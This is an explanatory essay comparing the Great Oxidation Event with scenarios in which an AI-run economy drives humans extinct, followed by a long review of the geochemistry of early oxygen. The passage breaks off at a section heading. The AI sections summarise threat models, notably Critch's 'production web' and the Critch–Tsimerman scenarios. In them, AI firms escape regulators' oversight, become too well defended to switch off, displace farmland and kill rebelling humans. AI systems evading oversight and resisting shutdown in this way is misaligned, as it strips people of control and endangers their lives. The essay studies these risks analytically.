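# The Great Oxidation Event and Other Life-Driven Extinctions as Precedents for AI Economies

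## What does the comparison between oxygen and AI economies claim?

The Great Oxidation Event began about 2.4 billion years ago, when free oxygen started to build up in Earth's atmosphere and persist for the first time. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, which had evolved a form of photosynthesis that uses water and releases oxygen as waste. Most other organisms at the time were anaerobes, which live without oxygen, and oxygen harms many of them. Popular accounts therefore often describe the event as one of the first great die-offs, though the evidence for a die-off is much weaker than the evidence for the rise in oxygen.

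Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence treat the event as a precedent. In January 2026 the economist James Miller argued that cyanobacteria were better than their rivals at living off sunlight and water, and that their waste poisoned the anaerobes. He concludes that a system which is simply better at turning inputs into outputs can push an environment past what others tolerate, "without malice or explicit targeting". He classes this as an externality, a cost that falls on bystanders, alongside leaded petrol and orbital debris.

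The comparison predates the current debate about AI. Likavčan (2025), in *The Grass of the Universe*, credits it to Peter Haff, who in 2014 compared cyanobacteria to what he called the technosphere, the worldwide network of machines, power supplies, transport and bureaucracies. Haff drew a lesson about waste. Cyanobacteria had an excellent source of energy but no way of dealing with their waste, and an industry that burns fossil fuels and releases carbon dioxide is in much the same position. In Haff's version, the damage falls on humans, and because humans build the technosphere, it eventually affects the machinery too. The AI version removes this dependence, since machines that build and repair other machines would not need humans.

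### An economy that no longer needs people

Andrew Critch, who studies AI risk at the University of California, Berkeley, tells a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing technology companies sell office software that reads a firm's cash flows and correspondence and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads. Highly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms, which Critch calls the production web, can then run without supplies from any other firm, and their human staff leave with generous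 retirement packages.

For a while people benefit, because goods are very cheap. Low prices also make antitrust policy ineffective, since it looks for harm to consumers. The firms stop using human-run banks because they are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace the transactions. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives leave out human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, to switch off. Resources that humans need and machines do not then run down until nobody can live. Critch includes atmospheric oxygen among these resources, along with arable land and drinking water, but gives no mechanism or rate for its loss. In the Great Oxidation Event, by contrast, the harm came from rising oxygen.

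Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and governments demand fuller reports from firms, until countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax theirs or fall behind. His point is that all three versions end the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that keeps heading toward the same outcome whoever carries out each step, as a group walking to a restaurant still gets there if one member wanders off. In the production web, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going in the same direction, so fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may not be enough to stop it. Critch acknowledges forerunners, including the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an "ascended economy" of companies that trade without humans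 and gradually come to disregard human values.

A more detailed scenario followed in July 2025. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI might lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans according to whether states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody intended the deaths. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recounts that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

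In their unintentional scenario, language models take over business correspondence by 2026. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, until they make up perhaps 2 percent of the figures on a big city's streets. People befriend them, and by 2028 or 2029 there is a wide debate over whether they are sentient. More and more jurisdictions give some robots legal rights, and in some countries AI advisers to politicians become elected officials. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and soon they make and buy most of the world's economic output. Humans are now a minority of customers and voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines are more profitable than crops, so they replace farmland in one region after another. In some places, pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines also rises. Within a few years after the world gives up farming, most of the remaining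 humans have died of starvation or other side effects.

When some people turn to violence to regain control, the machines kill them as pests, which seems to conflict with the label "unintentional". Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule, an intent to kill even part of humanity makes a scenario intentional if that intent started the mass death. Here the killing comes late, in response to revolt, and hunger causes most of the deaths. The story would still end in extinction if the machines did not kill the rebels.

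Critch has also estimated the probability of this kind of outcome. In his October 2024 essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gives about a 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any work a human can) and dies out as a result. He gives a further 50 percent chance that humanity survives that first danger but dies out more slowly as it gradually cedes the Earth to AI, which leaves a 15 percent chance of survival. He places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. The essay still gave these figures in September 2026.

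Critch's 50 percent estimate covers extinction by pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict, alone or in combination, so it is not only an estimate of death by industrial waste. His stated reason for expecting extinction involves a minority of people who have no counterpart in the story of the cyanobacteria. He thinks that between 1 and 10 percent of humans will tolerate the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls successionism, and that this minority will grow more powerful as the process goes on. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he guesses that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, already feel this way.

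### The terms

A *replicator* is anything that makes copies of itself. Bacteria are replicators, and so is a system of factories and robots that builds more factories and robots, even if no single robot in it could build another. In his healthtech essay, Critch lists the industries such a system would need, from mining and materials through construction and utilities to manufacturing and freight, and calls them the machine economy. Health care, farming, education and entertainment belong to what he calls the human economy, because they serve people and do nothing for machines.

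An *AI economy* means many AI-run firms and machines that trade, produce and expand with little or no human labour, and with no single AI in charge. Miller's own example is a single powerful system with one objective, like the AI in the well-known thought experiment that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Applying the oxygen comparison to an economy replaces that system with many competitors, which is a closer match in this respect because there were many cyanobacteria too.

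*By-product harm*, which ecologists call amensalism, is harm to others from waste or side effects that brings the producer no gain. A microbe whose waste poisons its neighbours may gain nothing from their deaths, whereas a lion gains food by killing a zebra, and two plants in one pot compete for the same water. In the AI stories, toxic pollution and falling oxygen fit this definition, but much of what kills people does not. When solar panels replace wheat, the machines gain the land, and humans lose a competition for a resource. The comparison is still useful because neither process requires hostility, but the Great Oxidation Event is a precedent for poisoning and only loosely for the loss of farmland.

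A *mass extinction* is the loss of a large share of species worldwide in a geologically short time. It differs from a fall in the total amount of living matter, because a disaster might kill most individuals without eliminating any species, or eliminate thousands of rare species while barely reducing the total. The AI stories concern only humans, who could die out without a mass extinction or survive one if they had a *refuge*, a place where a group survives after conditions elsewhere become lethal. In Likavčan's retelling of the oxygen story, some organisms survived by evolving ways to use oxygen, and others by retreating to places that remained free of it.

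### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out premise by premise. Assembled from their pieces, it runs:

1. Some organisms, as they spread, have transformed Earth's air, water or climate through their by-products.
2. These changes wiped out other organisms.
3. An AI economy would expand in a similar way.
4. The by-products of its expansion would harm humans and spare machines.

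The comparison is supposed to show that an AI economy could, or probably would, drive humans extinct without anyone or anything wanting them dead.

The argument includes two claims about the past that geologists and biologists can test. The first is that cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, and the second is that this oxygen caused an extinction. Nobody seriously doubts the first, but evidence for it does not count as evidence for the second, because an organism may transform the atmosphere without causing an extinction.

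The idea that an AI economy would spread as organisms do rests on competition. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article published the week after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, illustrates this with a thought experiment about two AI-run states in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One state focuses on its citizens' pleasures. The other spends less on its humans and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology. Over time the second grows stronger, may take over the first, and might eventually dispense with its humans. The details hardly matter as long as there are rivals. On this view, evolution would govern self-directed machines that redesign themselves just as it governs microbes, plants and animals. Competition also drives Critch's production web, with firms in place of states.

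The claim that humans would suffer and machines would not rests on a difference in their needs, from which people draw opposite conclusions. The Scientific American article also observes that machines can do without oxygen and organic food, and finds some hope in this because parties that need different things have less to fight over. The machines might be persuaded to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to humans. New ways of living do not always abolish old ones, and bacteria have persisted since animals and plants evolved. Critch sees the same difference as the danger, because firms that do not need clean water or breathable air have no reason of their own to look after either. Much depends on whether the machines' activity spills into the human environment.

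The harm described in these steps would also not lead to extinction unless it reached every refuge and people failed to stop it in time.

### Possible or probable

The comparison can support a weaker or a stronger conclusion, and evidence for one may do very little to support the other. The weaker one, the *possibility claim*, is that expanding replicators can cause extinction without hostile intent. One sound case is enough to establish it. That case need not look much like an economy, and if the oxygen example failed, another could replace it, even one from a pond. Such a case would also answer the common objection that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, which Gowers recalls as the starting point of his own main argument in January 2025. Cyanobacteria have no wants, so if their waste did wipe out other organisms, wants are not required to cause extinction.

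The *likelihood claim* is that an expanding AI economy would probably do this to humans. A single case is weak evidence for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand kinds of organism have at some time spread across the planet, and that three of them wiped out others with their waste. The possibility claim would be certain, and the historical frequency would be 0.3 percent. That frequency alone would not be enough for a forecast. The count might be biased, because uneventful expansions are easier to overlook than catastrophes. An AI economy might also resemble the three far more closely than it resembles the other 997, in which case the risk could be high despite the low frequency. The likelihood claim therefore needs both a frequency and an argument that an AI economy closely resembles the harmful cases.

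Writers do not always make clear which of the two they mean. Miller's sentence about what a better system "can" do asserts only a possibility, but the essay it comes from argues that superintelligent AI poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman more plainly present their scenarios as possibilities to avoid, not as inevitable, and wrote them for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it could happen. Critch's 50 percent is a very strong claim about likelihood, but he bases it on his expectations about industry and successionists, not on the oxygen precedent or any tally of past extinctions.

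The difference also matters for decisions. Gowers points out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is a strong reason to act even for someone who thinks extinction unlikely. But the probability can fall by that much only if it is at least 0.1 percent to begin with. The possibility claim does not establish that, because an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance is also possible.

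## How did cyanobacteria fill the air with oxygen?

Cyanobacteria probably released oxygen for several hundred million years before it began to build up in the air. Volcanic gases, iron dissolved in the sea and methane from other microbes reacted with the oxygen about as fast as it appeared. The Great Oxidation Event began when the supply of oxygen overtook the supply of these substances. Geochemists agree on this, but they still disagree about which supply changed.

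### Photosynthesis with water

Photosynthesis uses light to turn carbon dioxide into organic matter. For this a cell needs electrons, which it usually takes from a substance that contains hydrogen. Catling (2014), in *The Great Oxidation Event Transition*, gives the general reaction as:

2H₂A + CO₂ + light → CH₂O + H₂O + 2A

Here CH₂O stands for organic matter, and A for whatever the hydrogen was bonded to in the original substance. The earliest photosynthetic microbes probably used plain hydrogen gas, which has no A. Later ones used hydrogen sulfide and left sulfur behind, and some took electrons from dissolved iron and left a rust-like solid. None of them released oxygen. Cyanobacteria use water, so A is oxygen, which leaves the cell as a gas.

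Splitting water takes more complicated chemistry, which is one reason biologists think this form of photosynthesis evolved last. Its advantage is that water does not run out. Hydrogen, hydrogen sulfide and dissolved iron come largely from volcanoes and hot springs on the seafloor, so the rate at which the Earth releases them limits the growth of any microbe that depends on them. *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* (Kasting and Ji, 2025) describes a model ecosystem in which hydrogen-using microbes could grow only as fast as hydrogen passed from the air into the sea. The deep ocean did hold a good deal of dissolved iron, but microbes could use it for photosynthesis only where currents carried it up into the light. Cyanobacteria in sunlit water could always get electrons from the water, so their growth depended instead on nutrients such as phosphorus.

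### Why burial matters

Photosynthesis that uses water makes one molecule of oxygen for each unit of organic matter. When an organism eats that matter, or when the matter decays in the presence of oxygen, the reaction runs backwards and consumes the same amount of oxygen. Catling estimates that this reverse reaction uses up almost all the oxygen made by photosynthesis today within about a century.

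Some oxygen remains only if mud buries organic matter before the two can react. About 0.1 to 0.2 percent of organic carbon is buried today, mostly in sediment that rivers carry onto the continental shelves. Photosynthesis now produces roughly 9,000 trillion moles of oxygen a year, and carbon burial leaves about 10 trillion moles (320 million tonnes) unused. The burial of pyrite, an iron sulfide that forms when seafloor bacteria consume organic matter, leaves nearly as much. A burst of cyanobacterial growth therefore raises oxygen in the long run only to the extent that it increases burial.

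### The sinks

Even this remainder may not accumulate, because of *sinks*, the processes that remove a substance from air or water. Volcanoes emit hydrogen, carbon monoxide and hydrogen sulfide, which all react with oxygen. Rocks that heat up underground without melting give off methane and hydrogen. Iron from seafloor vents also reacts with oxygen, and thick layered iron deposits from before the Great Oxidation Event show that the ancient ocean carried a lot of iron.

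Microbes supplied another sink. Methanogens, which live without oxygen, break down organic matter into methane and carbon dioxide. Wogan, Catling and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid timescale for an oxic transition during the Great Oxidation Event*, add this process to photosynthesis and get a net reaction:

CO₂ + 2H₂O → CH₄ + 2O₂

One molecule of methane can consume two of oxygen, so the gases can use each other up completely if they reach the air in that ratio. Wogan and colleagues think the Earth was close to this balance before oxygen rose. Today the air receives only about one molecule of methane for every eleven of oxygen, largely because other microbes in the seabed consume methane using sulfate, which was scarce in the early ocean.

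In that early atmosphere, an oxygen molecule lasted less than a day, while methane and hydrogen lasted around 10,000 years. Today, according to Catling, oxygen lasts about two million years and methane about ten years.

Volcanic gases can remove only a limited amount of oxygen, because extra oxygen does not make volcanoes emit more hydrogen. When burial leaves more oxygen than these gases can remove, the excess stays in the air. Oxidative weathering then becomes an important sink, as oxygen in rain and rivers reacts with iron, sulfides and old organic carbon in rocks on land. This weathering was negligible when the air held almost no oxygen, and it grew as oxygen rose. The first red beds, sediments on land stained by iron oxide, appear about 2.3 billion years ago. Weathering accounts for about 70 percent of oxygen removal today, and its growth helped stabilize oxygen at a new level.

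### The balance as a ratio

Catling expresses the balance before the rise as a ratio:

K = oxygen left by burial ÷ oxygen that volcanic and metamorphic gases can remove

Metamorphic gases come from heated rock. The ratio K leaves out weathering on land because that sink becomes large only once oxygen has risen. Oxygen remains a trace gas if K is below 1, however many cyanobacteria there are, but if K is above 1 it accumulates until weathering catches up.

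Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that burial leaves 5 trillion moles of oxygen a year and the gases can remove 6 trillion. K is then 5/6, or about 0.83. The gases remove all the oxygen, and the leftover gases build up until hydrogen escapes into space as fast as the surplus arrives. If the sink then slowly shrinks from 6 trillion to 4 trillion while the cyanobacteria carry on as before, measurements of the air would show almost no oxygen and little sign of the coming change until the sink reaches 5 trillion. At 4 trillion, K is 1.25 and 1 trillion moles of oxygen a year are left over.

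The air today holds about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles of oxygen, and 1 percent of that is 3.7 × 10¹⁷. At a surplus of 10¹² moles a year, reaching 1 percent takes

3.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹² = 370,000 years.

This is very fast for a geological change, but longer than our species has existed by most estimates. The calculation ignores feedback, such as increased weathering, and assumes the air starts with no reducing gases (gases that react with oxygen). In simulations by Wogan and colleagues, oxygen first had to clear those gases, which took about 1,500 to 60,000 years. In the run where oxygen rose highest, it took about 300,000 years to level off at 0.4 percent of the air, or 2 percent of today's amount. Their model uses much larger flows of gas than the calculation does, so the two agree only in rough scale.

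### A tipping point from ozone

In *Bistability of atmospheric oxygen and the Great Oxidation*, Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson (2006) proposed that the change was more abrupt than a simple balance implies. In their model, ozone makes two stable levels of oxygen possible under the same conditions, one below a hundred-thousandth of today's level and the other at least hundreds of times higher.

Oxygen and methane do not react readily until ultraviolet light splits water vapour in the lower atmosphere, producing a highly reactive fragment called hydroxyl. Hydroxyl reacts with methane, and what remains of the methane then consumes oxygen. But oxygen also forms ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. Once there is enough oxygen to make even a thin ozone layer, less hydroxyl forms, methane destroys oxygen more slowly, and oxygen rises further and makes more ozone. A small disturbance could therefore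 move the atmosphere from the low oxygen level to the high one, and a small disturbance in the other direction would not reverse the change.

Later models support the feedback but differ on whether there are strictly two states. Gregory, Claire and Rugheimer (2021) found steady states below 0.00006 percent oxygen and above 0.2 percent, with very few in between. Wogan and colleagues produced steady levels in that gap, but only by holding gas flows constant. Natural flows vary, and in their model a 5 percent swing in methane over 10,000 years made oxygen rise and fall almost ten-thousandfold. At first, a very large volcanic eruption could also remove the newly accumulated oxygen in about a century. Higher levels were more secure because there was more oxygen to remove.

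### Dating the rise

The best evidence for the date comes from sulfur in old rocks. Sulfur has four stable isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Most processes that separate them do so in proportion to mass. Sulfur-34 is two units heavier than the common sulfur-32, and sulfur-33 is one unit heavier, so a change in sulfur-34 normally comes with about half as large a change in sulfur-33. Geochemists measure any departure from this rule as:

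Δ³³S = δ³³S − 0.515 × δ³⁴S

Each δ is the difference, in parts per thousand, between a sample and a standard. If a rock has a δ³⁴S of 10, the rule predicts a δ³³S of 5.15. A measured δ³³S of 8 would differ from that prediction by 2.85.

Departures reach about 12 parts per thousand before the Great Oxidation Event and almost vanish after about 2.3 billion years ago. In experiments, only ultraviolet light acting on sulfur dioxide in air without oxygen has produced anything like the old pattern. An ozone layer would block the necessary light, and oxygen would turn all the sulfur into sulfate, which mixes in the sea and averages the departures away. With almost no oxygen, some of the sulfur falls as sulfate and some as pure sulfur, with departures in opposite directions that the rocks can preserve separately. Wogan and colleagues put the cut-off at about one part of oxygen in five million parts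 of air, roughly a millionth of today's level. Many papers use an older threshold ten times as high.

Kasting and Ji write that the publication of this sulfur record in 2000 largely ended the dispute over the date, although nobody fully understands how the pattern forms. Detailed simulations of the sulfur chemistry have failed to reproduce the pattern's size, and Kasting and Ji favour a different mechanism that still needs a laboratory test. Riverbeds and soils also support the date. Older riverbeds contain grains of pyrite and uranium oxide that oxygenated water would have dissolved, and ancient soils change from iron-poor to oxidised at about the same time.

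The sulfur pattern shows when oxygen passed a very low threshold, but gives little indication of how high it rose. Catling puts oxygen at 0.2 to 2 percent of the air for much of the following billion years or more, against 21 percent today. Kasting and Ji argue for about a tenth of today's level, near the top of that range. Before settling at these lower levels, oxygen may have overshot to between 1 and 40 percent of today's level and collapsed by about 2.06 billion years ago, according to *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* (2025).

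### The long delay

The start of oxygen production is harder to date than its accumulation. The oldest fossils that researchers identify as cyanobacteria are only about 1.9 billion years old, younger than the oxygen rise, according to *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* (2025), so researchers look for earlier chemical traces. Kasting and Ji cite chromium and molybdenum isotopes that suggest some oxygen production about 3.0 billion years ago, and nitrogen, carbon and sulfur isotopes that suggest it had become widespread by about 2.7 billion years ago. Estimates from the rate of genetic change put the origin of modern cyanobacteria at 3.2 billion years ago, give or take 300 million. Catling's review also listed, with a warning, molecules in 2.7-billion-year-old rocks that seemed to come from cyanobacteria, but later work discredited that evidence.

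These dates imply a delay of roughly 300 to 600 million years. During that time, oxygen could build up in "oases", such as mats of cyanobacteria and patches of surface ocean, while the air above held almost none. Calculations by Kasting and Ji suggest that oxygen leaking from an oasis would have drifted downwind in a plume and disappeared within hours. Some anaerobes would therefore have encountered oxygen locally long before it spread through the atmosphere, which matters when estimating how many of them it later poisoned.

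### One rise or several?

The sulfur pattern first disappears about 2.43 billion years ago, but it seems to come back. In *A 200-million-year delay in permanent atmospheric oxygenation*, Poulton, Bekker and Cumming (2021) analysed marine sediments from South Africa and concluded that oxygen crossed the threshold repeatedly for about 200 million years. They concluded that it stayed above the threshold permanently only from about 2.22 billion years ago, 100 million years later than the usual estimate.

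One objection is that rocks can inherit the pattern. Oxygen in the air weathers old pyrite, and the sulfur washes into new sediment, still carrying the ancient pattern. *Constraining the rise of oxygen with oxygen isotopes* (2019) reports a clear case from Western Australia. Sulfate minerals there carry departures of up to 1.55 parts per thousand, but the oxygen in them shows that the sulfur came from rocks weathering on land under an atmosphere that already contained oxygen. Such inheritance may help explain why the pattern ends at different times on different continents, a mismatch that *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* (2018) documents.

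A second South African core, drilled less than 5 kilometres away through the same layers, contains none of the late departures. Uveges, Izon and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling discrepant minor sulfur isotope records of the Great Oxidation Event*, tried to explain how both records could be correct. They estimated that sulfur inherited through weathering would produce departures of at most about 0.5 parts per thousand worldwide, and about 1.5 near especially rich South African rocks. The largest late value in Poulton's core is 2.9, so inherited sulfur is unlikely to explain it. They then simulated sampling the second core. If each return to oxygen-free air had left a layer about 1.4 metres thick, 60 samples would have missed every such layer in only 2 of 1,000 trials. The layers must therefore be thinner, and new samples from Poulton's core showed that the largest departure spans at most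 40 centimetres of rock. Uveges and colleagues conclude that the returns were probably real but lasted perhaps tens of thousands of years each. They still want a grain-by-grain check that no old pyrite washed in intact.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event* (Heard, Ostrander and colleagues, 2025) reports a one-way shift towards more oxygen in shallow seas worldwide, based on vanadium isotopes from the same core that Poulton's team used. The study had no suitable samples from a stretch of about 200 metres in the middle of the core, so the shift is a difference between two averages and could hide shorter swings. *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode* (Alcott, Mills and colleagues, 2026), which also uses this core, argues for large swings.

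Short relapses to low oxygen fit the sensitivity that Wogan and colleagues found in their model, though they say a single rise remains plausible. The case for relapses after about 2.32 billion years ago depends heavily on one core. Oxygen eventually rose for good either way, but relapses would have given anaerobes a series of reprieves rather than a single lasting change.

### More oxygen or weaker sinks?

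K could rise above 1 only if burial left more oxygen or the sinks shrank. Catling reports little support for the explanation that cyanobacteria evolved only shortly before oxygen rose, because it requires dismissing all the separate signs of earlier oxygen. That explanation would give organisms the most responsibility, since a single biological invention would have changed the atmosphere almost at once.

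Another possibility is that cyanobacteria were already widespread but burial increased. Carbon isotopes allow a rough test. Photosynthesis takes up light carbon more readily than heavy carbon, so buried organic matter averages about −25 parts per thousand on the usual scale, while limestone averages about 0. The carbon that enters the sea and air from volcanoes and rivers averages about −5. If f is the share of carbon that ends up buried as organic matter, then

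−5 = f × (−25) + (1 − f) × 0,

which gives f = 0.2. On one reading of the data this share has stayed near a fifth for 3.5 billion years, which leaves little room for a lasting increase in burial before the oxygen rise. The data are noisy, though, and some geochemists do see an increase over time. There was also a dramatic burst of burial between about 2.2 and 2.06 billion years ago, but it came too late to have started the event and was probably one of its effects.

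Alcott and colleagues offer a newer argument for greater production, at least during the pulses. They propose that melting ice after a global glaciation washed phosphorus into the sea and fertilised the cyanobacteria. Ice and rock would therefore have controlled how much oxygen the cyanobacteria could make. In their model, phosphorus input rises from 70 to 170 percent of today's rate for about 100,000 years. Recycling of phosphorus from the seabed prolongs the effect, and oxygen approaches 1 percent of today's level before iron minerals trap the phosphorus and production falls.

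Alternatively, the sinks may have weakened while cyanobacteria kept producing oxygen much as before. An early version of this idea held that the Earth's mantle, the deep rock that feeds volcanoes, gradually became more oxidised, so volcanoes released less hydrogen. Catling points to old lavas which suggest that the mantle changed too little to explain the rise in oxygen. Within the limits they allow, about 3 percent of the hydrogen in volcanic gases would have been hydrogen gas, compared with 2 percent today, and the rest would have been in steam. However, Wogan and colleagues cite mantle data from 2020 that may revive the idea. Others propose a shift from undersea volcanoes to volcanoes on land, whose hotter gases remove less oxygen, but that shift would have to be very large to matter.

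Catling helped develop another explanation, in which the crust lost hydrogen to space. Methane carries hydrogen high into the atmosphere, where sunlight breaks the molecule apart and some of the hydrogen escapes. For every four hydrogen atoms lost, the Earth gains the equivalent of one oxygen molecule. As the crust slowly oxidised, heated rocks gave off less hydrogen and methane, so these gases removed less oxygen from the air. The composition of the crust supports this account. The crust, sea and air hold about 2.5 × 10²¹ moles of surplus oxygen, mostly in iron minerals. If photosynthesis had produced all of it, the crust would hold a matching amount of organic carbon, but it holds less than 1.3 × 10²¹ moles. With methane at 1,000 parts per million, hydrogen escape would have added about 7 trillion moles of oxygen a year, or 2.8 × 10²¹ over 400 million years, which is more than enough to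 account for the difference.

On this account, cyanobacteria supplied the oxygen, methanogens helped remove the hydrogen, and slow changes in the crust determined when oxygen built up in the air. The explanations can also work together, since a long decline in the oxygen sinks could have brought K close to 1 before pulses of phosphorus raised it above 1.

Cyanobacteria were necessary in every account of how oxygen rose. Kasting and Ji estimate that without photosynthesis, oxygen at the Earth's surface would have been around a hundred-billionth of today's level. But unless cyanobacteria evolved very late, they released oxygen for hundreds of millions of years while the atmosphere hardly changed, so their spread was not enough by itself. The first step in the comparison with AI, that organisms transformed the air through their by-products as they spread, is therefore right about where the oxygen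 came from but leaves out the sinks that consumed it.

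## Did the rise of oxygen cause a mass extinction?

Nobody knows whether the rise of oxygen caused a mass extinction. Oxygen harms unprotected cells, so it probably killed huge numbers of anaerobes wherever it reached them. But microbes of that age left no fossils from which anyone could count species, and the striking percentages in popular accounts don't measure species loss.

Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan's *Microcosmos* (1986), a history of microbial life for general readers, made the catastrophe famous as the "oxygen holocaust". Margulis, a biologist, and Sagan, her son and a science writer, described a worldwide pollution crisis that killed many kinds of microbes, while others evolved defences and eventually ways to use oxygen. They had no record of extinct species, so they argued from chemistry. Oxygen poisons many anaerobes today, and anaerobes dominated the early Earth, so they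 reasoned that oxygen must have killed a great many of them.

Scholarly articles now sometimes state as fact that the rise of oxygen caused a mass extinction. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen*, from a physiology journal, calls the extinction "one of the most disastrous biological events that our planet has ever known". It also describes oxygen rising to a pressure of around 150 millimetres of mercury, close to today's level. That is near the top of the range of estimates for the temporary overshoot, which runs from about 1 percent of today's level to 100 percent and possibly more. Most estimates for the billion years after the overshoot are a tenth of today's level or less. The difference matters because the argument that oxygen poisoned existing life depends on how much oxygen there was.

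### What oxygen does to a cell

Oxygen gas reacts slowly with most of the molecules in a cell. Most of the harm comes from the substances it turns into as it picks up electrons one at a time:

O₂ → superoxide → hydrogen peroxide → hydroxyl → water

Many enzymes pass electrons along, and a stray oxygen molecule can take one and become superoxide. Superoxide and hydrogen peroxide then attack the small clusters of iron and sulfur atoms on which many enzymes depend. A damaged cluster loses an iron atom and the enzyme stops working. The loose iron makes matters worse by reacting with more hydrogen peroxide:

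Fe²⁺ + H₂O₂ → Fe³⁺ + OH⁻ + OH•

The last product is hydroxyl, the same fragment that destroys methane in the air. Inside a cell it reacts with almost anything it touches, including DNA.

*Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* (Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues, 2019) describes oxygen as a significant toxicant to all life, including organisms that breathe it. Aerobic organisms survive because they have protective enzymes. One turns superoxide into oxygen and hydrogen peroxide, and another, catalase, turns hydrogen peroxide into oxygen and water. Many anaerobes have weaker defences or rely on enzymes that oxygen disables, such as nitrogenase, which converts nitrogen gas into a form that cells can use.

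Life began in water without oxygen, so its basic chemistry evolved with no need to resist oxygen. *How did life survive Earth's great oxygenation?* (Fischer, Hemp and Valentine, 2016) argues that the sudden appearance of oxygen would therefore have put cells under severe stress. Cyanobacteria were the first at risk, because they produced oxygen as waste inside their own cells. The paper suggests that they initially relied on existing systems that happened to give some protection, and that specialised defences evolved later.

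*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* compares two groups of microbes at a modern sulfur-rich site that resembles parts of the early Earth. The community that lives without oxygen is extremely diverse, while the one in oxygen-exposed water is much less so. The study attributes the difference to oxygen and suggests that oxygen curtailed many ancient lineages across the planet's surface. A single site is weak evidence for that, since the two habitats may differ in other ways. Oxygen-sensitive lineages also still live at the site, close to water that would harm them.

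### Did oxygen freeze the planet?

Oxygen may also have killed indirectly, by cooling the climate. The Sun was about a sixth fainter 2.4 billion years ago, and methane, a strong greenhouse gas, may have helped keep the sea from freezing. As oxygen accumulated, it would have turned much of that methane into water and carbon dioxide, which traps less heat per molecule than methane does.

The Earth did go through severe ice ages at about this time, often called the Huronian glaciations after rocks near Lake Huron in Canada. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans Induced by the Paleoproterozoic Snowball Earth Events* counts at least three global ones, and possibly four. According to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, ice sometimes reached close to the equator, which suggests that most or all of the planet froze in a "snowball Earth". Some geologists dispute this,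 partly because the magnetic evidence for where the continents were is hard to interpret in rocks so old.

In 2005 Robert Kopp and colleagues proposed the most direct link between oxygen and the ice. They suggested that cyanobacteria evolved shortly before the glaciation and produced oxygen that destroyed the methane keeping the planet warm. This can only be right if oxygen rose before the ice formed.

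For years, poor dates left it uncertain whether the global glaciations or the rise of oxygen came first. One set of South African lavas lies among glacial deposits, and magnetic evidence suggests the lavas erupted near the equator. Geologists had long dated them to about 2.22 billion years ago. In 2017 a team led by Ashley Gumsley of Lund University measured uranium and lead in tiny crystals from the lavas and related rocks, and got a date of about 2.426 billion years ago. This put the first of the glaciations and the first rise of oxygen in the same interval, between roughly 2.46 and 2.43 billion years ago, but did not show which came first.

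The order is clearer in two drill cores from north-west Russia. Warke, Di Rocco and colleagues (2020), in *The Great Oxidation Event preceded a Paleoproterozoic "snowball Earth"*, found the sulfur pattern of oxygen-free air in the older rocks but not in the younger ones. Glacial deposits lie about 60 metres above the sediments that lack the pattern. Oxygen therefore crossed the threshold between 2.501 and 2.434 billion years ago, before the ice arrived. The pattern returns within the glacial rocks, but only in layers full of debris from elsewhere, and Warke and colleagues attribute it to old sulfur in that debris.

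This result rules out the idea that a glaciation led to the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis. It does not confirm Kopp's version, because gaps in the rocks make it unclear how much time passed between the rise of oxygen and the glaciation. Like Catling, Warke and colleagues doubt that cyanobacteria evolved so late. They propose that a collapse in methane both cooled the climate and ended the sulfur pattern. They favour a sudden cause because the climate tends to offset slow cooling. As the climate cools, rocks weather more slowly and remove less carbon dioxide, so over about a million years the gas builds up again and warms the planet.

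Oxygen is not the only possible cause of the ice ages. Gumsley's team points to huge volcanic eruptions on a large landmass near the equator, where fresh lava weathers quickly and removes carbon dioxide from the air. The later ice ages may also have raised oxygen levels. Alcott and colleagues note that oxygen peaked between glaciations, which fits their proposal that meltwater fertilised the cyanobacteria. The sulfur pattern also ends at different times on different continents, which makes the order of events harder to establish.

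A planet-wide freeze would have killed an enormous number of organisms, including cyanobacteria, through cold and darkness. If oxygen triggered such a freeze, it harmed many organisms besides anaerobes. But the glaciations left no record of how many microbial species there were either, and both cyanobacteria and anaerobes survived them.

### How anaerobes survived

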